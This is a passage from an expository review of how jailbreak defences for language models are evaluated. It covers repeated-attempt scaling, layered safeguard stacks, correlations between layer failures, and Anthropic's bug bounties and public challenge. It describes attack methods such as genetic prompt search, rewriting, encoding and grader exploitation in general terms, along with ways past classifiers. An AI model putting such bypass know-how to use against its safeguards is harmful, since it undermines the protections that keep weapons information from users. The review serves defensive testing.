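where *α* comes from the estimated distribution and is smaller when more behaviours are very hard to obtain. If 40% of behaviours remain unbroken after 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000.

The team tested 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumed that each behaviour's observed success rate was its true one, was wrong by 12.04 points. If the first 100 attempts at a behaviour all failed, this method predicted that later attempts would fail too. But when each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the first 100 will all fail about 90% of the time.

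The formula assumes that every behaviour has some chance of being elicited, so it predicts that success will eventually approach 100%. If a safeguard blocks some behaviours completely, the true curve will level off and the forecast will be too high. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that *α* rises slowly with the number of attempts in small open models. If *α* rises this way, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low at very large numbers of attempts. Biroli's method counts behaviours that were never elicited as not yet elicited, instead of treating them as safe or excluding them.

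Both methods apply to independent attempts. They can't predict the success of an attacker who learns from each reply, which testers have to measure.

### How the budget changes a measured reduction

A safeguard's benefit can shrink a great deal as the attacker makes more attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE, a defence in which the model assesses a request before answering it. They sent 100 disguised requests up to 100 times each, with and without SAGE.

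| Model | Success per attempt, without and with SAGE | Reduction | Behaviours obtained in 100 attempts, without and with SAGE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% and 4.7% | 91% | 95% and 67% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7% and 1.8% | 96% | 96% and 22% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.7% and 0.2% | 99.6% | 97% and 15% | 85% |

On Llama, SAGE stopped most attempts, but an attacker who kept trying could still elicit two thirds of the behaviours. Many of the answers were too general to be of much use. When the team counted only answers with practical details, attackers elicited 24, 8 and 1 of the 100 behaviours from the three defended models.

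The ranking of two defences can also depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. In another test on Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%, but the attacker obtained 12 behaviours despite SAGE and 10 despite the classifier. If every attempt that got through succeeded, 10,000 attempts would produce about 20 successes against SAGE, spread over 12 behaviours, and about 440 against the classifier, spread over 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's weakness to the model making a fresh judgement every time it answers, which gives it another chance to make a mistake with each repetition.

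Rankings of attacks also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 Mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ranking of models by robustness changes when testers generate many responses instead of one.

A curve of success against budget would show all of this, and testers can draw one from a single set of recorded attempts. If a behaviour fell *k* times in *M* attempts, the chance that *N* of those attempts, chosen at random, include at least one success is

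1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance is 2% for one attempt and 19% for ten. Averaging over behaviours gives one point on the curve for each value of *N*. To measure a safeguard's effect, testers need two curves, one with the safeguard and one without. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a further baseline of plain requests with the same number of attempts, which separates the effect of the jailbreak from that of asking repeatedly.

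The number of queries is only a rough measure of the resources an attacker uses. One step of optimising a prompt can take up to 100 times as much computation as generating another response, so two attacks with the same number of queries may require very different amounts of computation. A useful report therefore also gives the amount of computation and the use of any other models.

On the curve, a behaviour counts as obtained if any attempt works, which is a suitable measure when an attacker needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a success only if all *k* attempts work, which measures how reliable a jailbreak is. If an attack works 90% of the time and attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

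### Success across attack configurations

Most attack methods have settings, such as the prompt template or the number of rounds of revision. Authors often publish the result for the most successful combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested many combinations of settings for two methods, one that revises a prompt repeatedly and one that encodes it, using the same 100 harmful requests each time.

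| Method and model | Configurations | Average success | Best configuration | Requests obtained by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Revision, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate can exaggerate how well the method usually works and understate what an attacker can obtain by trying several configurations, so the paper proposes a measure for each problem. The **Variant Sensitivity Measure** is the gap between the best and average success rates, divided by the best. It is 0.80 for the encoding method on Mistral, where the best rate is five times the average. The last column shows **Union Coverage**, the share of requests for which at least one configuration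 succeeded.

Both measures depend on which configurations testers include. Adding a dozen useless ones would lower the average and raise the sensitivity measure without changing the threat. Union Coverage also combines the effects of different settings and extra attempts, because 36 configurations give an attacker 36 chances at each request. Running the best configuration 36 times would show how much of the gain comes from repetition alone. To test safeguards, testers should run the same configurations on the protected and unprotected systems and report Union Coverage for both.

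### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

One successful attack proves that a defence can fail. When an attack fails, the attacker may simply not have been good enough, so testers can look for signs of a weak attack before they credit the defence.

The simplest way to check an attack is to run it on the undefended model. In the 2025 study, the search failed in a quarter of the scenarios on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so its failures in those scenarios are not evidence that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues used a stricter check for image classifiers. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% suggests a fault in the attack.

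An attack should also succeed at least as often when the attacker has more knowledge or a larger budget. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. If the better-informed attacker had done worse, the testers would have had reason to suspect a fault in the attack.

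Testers can keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising, but a plateau may show only that one attack method has reached its limit. The search in the 2025 study usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. In 29 scenarios that were also used in the contest, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the contestants, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

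A curve can also rise again after a flat stretch. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker made little progress until midway through training, when it found a few partial successes and quickly improved on them. Testers who stopped early would have reported that the defence was strong. This is a reason to use several kinds of attack and repeat each from different starting points, especially as Nasr and colleagues believe the results of their search varied widely between runs.

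Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues discovered that 100 attempts in an early version of their experiment were one attempt repeated, because they had sent the same prompt each time to a model set to always give its most probable answer. To check for this, they now divide the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that the attempts differed. A low value suggests that they did not, unless the system returns the same refusal message whenever it blocks a request.

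An automated attacker may learn to get high scores from the grader without defeating the defence. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase until the model was likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

Testers can also check directly whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes an active test that does this for image classifiers. The test could have exposed weak evaluations of 11 out of 13 defences that other researchers later broke. It would need adapting for language models, perhaps by leaving a known gap in a copy of the safeguards and seeing whether the attacker finds it. An attacker who misses the gap is too weak to support a claim of robustness, but one who finds it may still miss others.

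## Experiments on complete stacks of safeguards

Researchers ran most of the adaptive attacks described above against individual defences, not complete stacks. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published detailed measurements of how layers perform separately, in pairs and as a complete stack.

### Three questions about layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three estimands that earlier work had often confused.

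| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the same behaviours fall when an attacker targets each layer separately? | Run a separate attack on each layer and compare the lists of behaviours obtained |
| Do two layers fail on the same prompt? | Send identical prompts to both layers |
| What does an attacker achieve against the assembled stack? | Attack the whole stack at once |

The answer to one question does not settle the others. Suppose an attacker gets a request about nerve agents past an input classifier with one disguise and past a probe with another. If each layer blocks the disguise that beat the other, neither prompt gets past the pair, even though both layers failed on the same request and so appear to share a weakness. The attacker might still find another disguise that beats both, and only an attack on the assembled stack would reveal it. The correlation formula given earlier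 applies only to the second question.

### Seven layers tested separately

The main target was Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they needed some attacks to succeed in order to study how layers fail. They repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, which refuses much more readily. They tested both models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

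The main attack was a genetic search, which recombines sentences from a fixed pool and keeps the most promising prompts. It tried about 720 candidates per behaviour, and the attacker knew which defence was in place. The researchers ran it three times from different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts against each defence. They also used a rewriting attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and revises its own prompt, but this tried only about 24 candidates per behaviour.

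The table gives the results on Vicuna. The last column includes refusals by the model itself.

| Layer | How it works | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual surface patterns | 74% | 24% | 8% |
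| Early-layer probe | Reads activations early in the network | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the network | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard classifier | Checks the prompt and the answer with a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

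Only the guard classifier cut the genetic search's success rate by much, from 74% to 3%, a relative reduction of 96%. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of the rewriting attack's attempts also failed against the classifier. However, 78% failed without any added layer, so the classifier lowered that attack's success rate to 19%, a relative reduction of only about 13%, even though the attack had a thirtieth of the budget. The rewriting attack changed the request itself, while the genetic search surrounded it with text that the classifier flagged as a jailbreak.

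The refusal-priming prompt had the opposite pattern. It made no difference to the genetic search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, more than any other layer did. A developer that tested with only one of these attacks would have kept a different layer depending on which attack it used.

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests written in plain words, but none of the 300 prompts that the genetic search had optimised against it. The probe also blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones, although the researchers had allowed only 1% false refusals on general instructions.

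### Repeating the attack as a control

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether layers share weaknesses by attacking each layer separately with the genetic search and correlating the lists of behaviours on which the attack succeeded. A correlation of 1 means that the attack succeeded on exactly the same behaviours against both layers, and 0 means that the two lists are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs that did not include the guard classifier.

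A mix of hard and easy requests, as in the earlier example, would make any two lists similar, so these values alone don't show that the layers share blind spots. The researchers therefore ran the same attack three times on the undefended model and compared the resulting lists with one another. The correlations were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. No safeguard was present, so this similarity must come from the model, the requests, the attack and the grader.

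Five of the fifteen pairs had correlations above 0.62, but none exceeded it by more than 0.026. The control's three values differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish any pair of layers from the same attack run twice with no layers. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, since its control was 0.30 and only one pair was above that.

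This does not mean that the layers fail independently, which would give correlations near zero. The similarity comes mostly from differences between behaviours, since the average correlation dropped from 0.585 to 0.171 when the researchers accounted for how often attacks on each behaviour succeeded without safeguards. The guard classifier's pairs had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because it blocked nearly everything, and a list with only three successes can show little correlation with another list.

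The control needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two control runs had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of layers had a higher one. After a third run, the average correlation between control runs fell to 0.30, and eight pairs of layers exceeded it.

### Sending every layer the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed next collected the final prompts from all eight genetic searches on Vicuna, one search for each layer and one for the undefended model. They sent all 800 prompts to every layer.

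The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts, a correlation of 1, because neither blocked anything and the user always received the model's own answer. Both also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model. Without that comparison, a reader could have thought the two layers shared a flaw, when in fact both were inactive. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so four of the seven layers made almost no difference.

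A layer can also block many prompts without offering much protection. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but almost the same attacks succeeded with the probe in place as without it (correlation 0.965). Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly statistic blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more.

### The assembled stack

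The researchers then attacked several combinations directly with the genetic search. They also calculated a projection for each combination, which was the share of behaviours for which every separate attack on its layers had succeeded.

| Layers on Vicuna | Projected success | Success against the best single layer | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 65% | 57% |
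| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The six weaker layers together reduced the jailbreak success rate by 17 percentage points (about 23%), from 74% for the undefended model to 57%. That was 8 points better than the best of them alone, but less than the projected 18. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer. The full stack reduced the success rate to 2%, but the guard classifier alone reduced it to 3%, and the test was too small to detect a difference between them. The 2% may also be specific to the genetic search, as the classifier's 3% was.

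Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between projected and measured success to interactions between layers. Luck in the separate attacks could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose someone attacks the undefended model twice, with the 74% success rate and the correlation of 0.62 from the control. The share of behaviours that fall both times is

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67.

This method would project a success rate of 67% for a stack of two layers that do nothing, even though each attack succeeds 74% of the time. That 7-point shortfall is close to the 7- to 9-point gaps for the four pairs. Requiring success in six separate attacks would lower the projection further. The results therefore show that the projection is too low, but not that the layers interfere with each other.

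Other projections from the same data give very different results. Multiplying the success rates for the six weaker layers gives only 14%, because this counts the attack's failures against the model itself six times. Starting from 74% and applying each layer's relative reduction in turn gives about 62%, slightly above the measured 57%. Readers therefore need to know which calculation produced a projected rate.

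On Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded 15% of the time without safeguards. The six weaker layers together reduced this to 6%, compared with a projected 1%. The best single layer alone had a rate of 5%. All 300 attacks on the full seven-layer stack failed, but so did all 500 harmless requests.

The baseline for Llama 2 was also too low. The search succeeded 50% of the time against the perturbation aggregator and 15% of the time against the undefended model. But when the researchers sent the prompts found against the aggregator to the undefended model, 42% succeeded there too, so most of the difference came from better prompts. Testers can avoid this error by sending the prompts from both searches to both systems.

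### False refusals add up

On Vicuna, the seven-layer stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. When the researchers tested the layers separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one layer, so the projected refusal rate for the stack was 60%. The stack refused all 60 of those requests and another 23 that no layer had refused by itself.

Luck in the attack can't explain this gap, because the harmless requests involved no search and the result was identical in all three runs. The layers do interact here. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the request, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

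The guard classifier alone allowed 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless requests. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success by about one percentage point and raised false refusals by 57 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the full stack refused 398 of 400.

No company could sell such a system, and the requests in the experiment look much more suspicious than an average user's. The experiment still shows that a developer can't find a stack's false refusal rate by testing each layer separately, particularly if some layers alter the request.

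### Two layers under repeated attack

In November 2026, Bayoumi and colleagues reported better results for the simpler combination described earlier, which adds protective instructions to each request and has the model review its own answer. They tested it first with one fixed prompt per behaviour, then against another small language model that could revise its prompt up to ten times.

| Model and test | Success without the defence | Success with it | Reduction |
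|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | 34.0% | 9.7% | 24.3 points (71%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive attack | 74.3% | 45.0% | 29.3 points (39%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | 21.7% | 4.0% | 17.7 points (82%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attack | 47.7% | 11.7% | 36.0 points (75%) |

The adaptive attacker succeeded more often in every case, but the defence still prevented many attacks. The defence reduced the success rate by more percentage points under adaptive attack, because the undefended rate rose more than the defended one. The relative reduction was smaller on both models, and much smaller on Qwen. The defence also raised false refusals by 10 points on Qwen and nearly 18 points on Llama.

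The attacker gained more from extra attempts than from reading the replies. In a test of 100 behaviours on Qwen with the defence in place, it elicited 48 of them when it could see the replies and 41 when it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The attacker had only ten attempts, so a more persistent one would probably succeed more often.

On Qwen, the fixed prompts would have succeeded 18.3% of the time with the prompt changes alone, and the review of the answer lowered this to 9.7%. The review depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing, which may be why the defence held up so much better on Llama. Even on Llama, the team could not establish that the defence beat a simple safety reminder, against which adaptive attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time.

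An earlier version of the defence shows how one layer can undermine the rest. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which requests needed the defence, so that it wouldn't affect harmless users. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The team then removed the classifier and applied the defence to every request.

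### Combining classifiers before and after the model

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) searched for good combinations among 15 defences. They ran 19 attacks on undefended models and kept five that worked well, with budgets of 5 to 80 queries per harmful request. They then tested defences that screen the prompt, change it or screen the answer.

The combination they recommend for security has two input classifiers, a safety reminder and three output classifiers. It lowered the attacks' success rates on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 by 97.4% on average. On a separate group of models, the quality score for ordinary answers fell by about 9%. The table shows how the combination's parts performed on Vicuna against two attacks that disguise the request.

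| Safeguards | SequentialBreak succeeds | ReNeLLM succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Safety reminder | 96% | 92% |
| Two input classifiers | 19% | 48% |
| Three output classifiers | 53% | 4% |
| Input and output classifiers | 19% | 1% |
| Input and output classifiers with the reminder | 5% | 5% |

The output classifiers stopped nearly half of the SequentialBreak attacks when used alone, but added nothing once the input classifiers were in place. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each set of classifiers alone would have predicted a 10% success rate against both together, but the measured rate was 19%. The reminder did almost nothing by itself, yet adding it to the classifiers cut SequentialBreak's success rate from 19% to 5%. On GPT-3.5, the same addition cut it from 15% to 6%. The reminder may have made the model's answers easier for the output classifiers to recognise.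 ReNeLLM's success rate rose from 1% to 5% when the reminder was added, although a change that small on 100 requests could be chance.

Tests of separate layers can therefore make a combination look either better or worse than it is. This conflicts with the consistently optimistic projections for the seven-layer stack, but the two studies used different methods. Luo and Han used much stronger classifiers and chose their attacks without regard to the defences. One of those attacks, called "Adaptive", was a fixed template in this study. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences. Such attacks can be effective. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that a pipeline that let through 0% of one attack's requests let through 71% under an attack designed for pipelines.

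The recommended combination also reduced jailbreak success on two newer small models, by an average of 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from zero to about 8% on both models.

The average reduction can mislead because it gives every attack the same weight. A smaller combination of safeguards on GPT-5.4-mini had an average reduction of only 92.3%, partly because one attack's success rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, a reduction of 75%. On 200 requests, that is a fall from four successes to one. If the safeguards had also stopped the last one, the average would have been five points higher. Adding up the successes of all five attacks gives a reduction of about 99%.

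### Layers that work in different ways

If layers tend to miss the same attacks, a developer could look for layers that detect harm by different means. Cunningham and colleagues tested this at Anthropic by comparing a probe with two external classifiers, which are separate models that read the text of an exchange. They ranked stored red-team exchanges by each detector's score. The probe's ranking differed more from the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings differed from each other, even though all three detectors were trained on similar data.

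This is evidence that the probe uses different signals, but two detectors could rank the exchanges quite differently and still both miss the few that matter most. The stronger evidence is that combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, at the same false refusal rate. All the exchanges came from earlier red-teaming, so nobody had designed them to beat this combination.

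*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern in a related field. It tested checks on the actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database, using 560 actions that the checks should block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text-matching rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

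Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

The two language models together were worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one language model were worth about 2.1. Using language models from different companies helped little. The result for the rules is based on only seven joint misses, so Yang does not claim to have shown that the rules and the language model are independent.

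Independence also helps little if a layer is weak. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection from an unfamiliar domain. Making a layer more accurate may not strengthen the stack, either. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by about 20% but caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Alotaibi and Ahmed, who could not distinguish any pair of layers from their control, but the studies measured different things. Anthropic and Yang gave every detector the same fixed inputs, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's control applied to separate attacks, each of which could search for a prompt that suited its target. Two layers may rarely miss the same ordinary attack, but a determined attacker may still obtain the same behaviours from both. Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared layers on identical prompts, but too many of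 their layers were inactive for the comparison to show much about different kinds of detector.

How much a system benefits from having different layers depends on how it connects them. In Anthropic's production system, the external classifier sees only the exchanges that the probe passes on. An attack that scores low enough on the probe gets through even if the classifier would have caught it, like the 116 requests that Bayoumi and colleagues' first classifier cleared. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the probe pass on over a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses.

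### From small open models to production systems

The seven-layer experiment is a poor guide to how well a commercial stack works. Several of its layers were simple filters that an informed attacker could avoid entirely, whereas companies such as Anthropic train their classifiers on large collections of jailbreaks. The genetic search could also test prompts against most of the filters without limit, while failed attempts on a commercial service may lead to a ban. The experiment covered only two 7-billion-parameter models and used single prompts, which leaves out attacks spread over a long conversation.

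Even the classifiers in these studies differ from commercial ones in scale. The five classifiers that Luo and Han recommend for security have 43 billion parameters in total, about six times as many as the Vicuna model they protect. At that ratio, a company would pay several times more to run its safeguards than to generate answers.

The errors in method are more likely to carry over to large models. A projection that ignores luck in the separate attacks will be wrong for a large model too, and a classifier that decides which requests get protection can let attacks through at any scale. The guard classifier's results were 3% under one attack and 19% under another, so testing with a single kind of attack can mislead any developer, although the size of the difference may not carry over.

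Researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the strongest systems, because correlations between failures are measurable only when failures are fairly common. Attacks on undefended Llama 2 succeeded 15% of the time, which was already low enough for the control to vary between 0.17 and 0.50. Luo and Han left out the leading commercial models because their attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system, which isn't enough to show whether its layers tend to fail together.

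## Human red-teaming and bug bounties

Companies also recruit people to attack their safeguards, a practice called **red-teaming**. A person can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else, so human red-teaming is usually adaptive. In a **bug bounty**, a company invites outsiders to attack its safeguards and pays them for the flaws they report. Anthropic published detailed results from several bounties in 2025 and 2026.

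### How a bounty works

In 2024, Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with independent security researchers. About 800 people applied. Sharma and colleagues had an earlier Claude model grade most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers. Screening for ethics makes testers less likely to misuse a jailbreak, but also less similar to the criminals whose attacks they are meant to simulate.

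Participants attacked the guarded model directly, and Anthropic described the system's architecture to them. Each had to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it reached half the unprotected model's average score. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. This feedback gave them an advantage over real attackers without scientific training, who would struggle to tell good answers from bad ones.

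The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the 85 reports that Anthropic analysed, jailbreaks succeeded on the easiest of the ten questions more than 30 times and on the hardest only four times. If a jailbreak must work on every question to count as universal, at most four reports could have qualified, however easy the other nine questions were.

Rewards affect what people look for. In the 2024 bounty, Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in total. An answer earned the full amount once it reached half the unprotected model's score, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a follow-up on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a maximum of $25,000, which later rose to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues also added a 5% bonus for each answer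 that reached three quarters of the unprotected model's score, and cut the rewards for strategies that answered fewer questions.

Anthropic now invites accepted participants in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* to report universal jailbreaks at any time and gives them free access to a test model.

### The 2024 bounty

Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours they spent from usage logs. They divided time into short periods and counted those in which each person sent a query, choosing the period length so that the estimates matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore cautious, although people may have overstated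 their hours in the survey.

Whether the participants found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition.

| What a report had to achieve | Reports that did |
|---|---|
| Answers to all ten questions, at half the unprotected model's score | 0 |
| Answers to at least seven questions, at half the unprotected model's score | 9 |
| Answers to at least six questions, as detailed as the unprotected model's | 0 |

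Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced all ten answers, and so reported none. Nine reports might have qualified under the majority threshold that Cunningham and colleagues later used.

Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were less dangerous than their scores suggested. Participants had often reworded a question in vague, harmless terms and received a long answer about general laboratory methods. These answers mentioned enough of the expected topics to pass the rubric but would not have told anyone how to make the weapon. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants had attacked the grading, the weakest part of the test. If so, the classifiers were less vulnerable than the nine reports suggest, but some of the 3,000 hours went into exploiting the grading rather than defeating the classifiers.

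One report did appear to answer all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a test of the whole system should count such a report, because the same error in a public product would have given attackers the harmful text.

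Sharma and colleagues also used the results to illustrate how far safeguards might hold back someone making a weapon. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of the process and a 40% chance of a partial one, because the best participant had obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports. If a ten-step process required a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. But jailbreaks in the bounty succeeded on some questions more than seven times as often as on others, and someone who needed only the easier ones would have done much better.

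The participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They never attacked the later system that reduced attack success from 86% to 4.4% in published results. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the bounty queries against another improved version, which refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. But this was a static test, because people had written the queries to beat the prototype.

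### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in sequence, one per level. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people passed the first level, so the participant count appears to exclude those who tried and failed to pass it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. One entry, from a team of two, was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another borderline because its author had to supply parts of one answer and modify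 the strategy for some other questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks.

Grading errors had little effect. The automated grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question, but Anthropic found that a better procedure would have changed only 0.26% of all verdicts.

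Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have investigated suspicious users and closed gaps. But a real attacker has no seven-day deadline. All four winners finished near the end, and more people might have succeeded in a second week.

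The prototype's survival in the bug bounty is statistically compatible with the later system's failure in the public challenge. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at the public challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, 3,000 hours of attacks would produce none 44% of the time, and 4,720 hours would produce none 28% of the time. The prototype may well have been stronger, given how much it refused, but surviving the bounty is weak evidence for that.

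### Vulnerability rates for four systems

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported bounty results for four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that got answers to at least six of the eight questions) by the number of queries, because some systems received many more attacks than others. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this reference from the published counts, using an exact method for rare events.

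| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

In the two-stage system, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The production system used a probe instead of the small classifier.

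The measured rate fell by a factor of 3.7 between the oldest system and the production system. To test whether luck could explain this, suppose the two were equally hard to break. The production system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22%, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22% chance of turning up there. The expected number is about three. The chance of seeing one or none is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

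Two equally strong systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the production system about 15% of the time. That is too often to rule out luck by the usual statistical standards. The counts are compatible with anything from a fall of more than a hundredfold to a rise of about 80%.

The fall may still be real. A factor of 3.7 is the best single estimate from the counts, and the production system's better results on stored attacks are one other reason to expect an improvement. All three newer systems also had lower rates than the oldest one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same calculation gives a 4.5% chance of a result that favourable if nothing had improved. This is suggestive, but the three systems are different, and they were combined after the results were known.

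More queries to the production system would have made the comparison more conclusive. With 695,000 queries, testers finding vulnerabilities at the same rate would have found three or four. A result of 13 against 4 would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

### Differences between the campaigns

These calculations assume that only the safeguards changed. In fact, Anthropic also changed the protected model, the questions and the rules of the bounty.

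The oldest system protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the change from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But a newer model may refuse more attacks by itself, or it may understand a complicated disguised request better and so answer in more detail.

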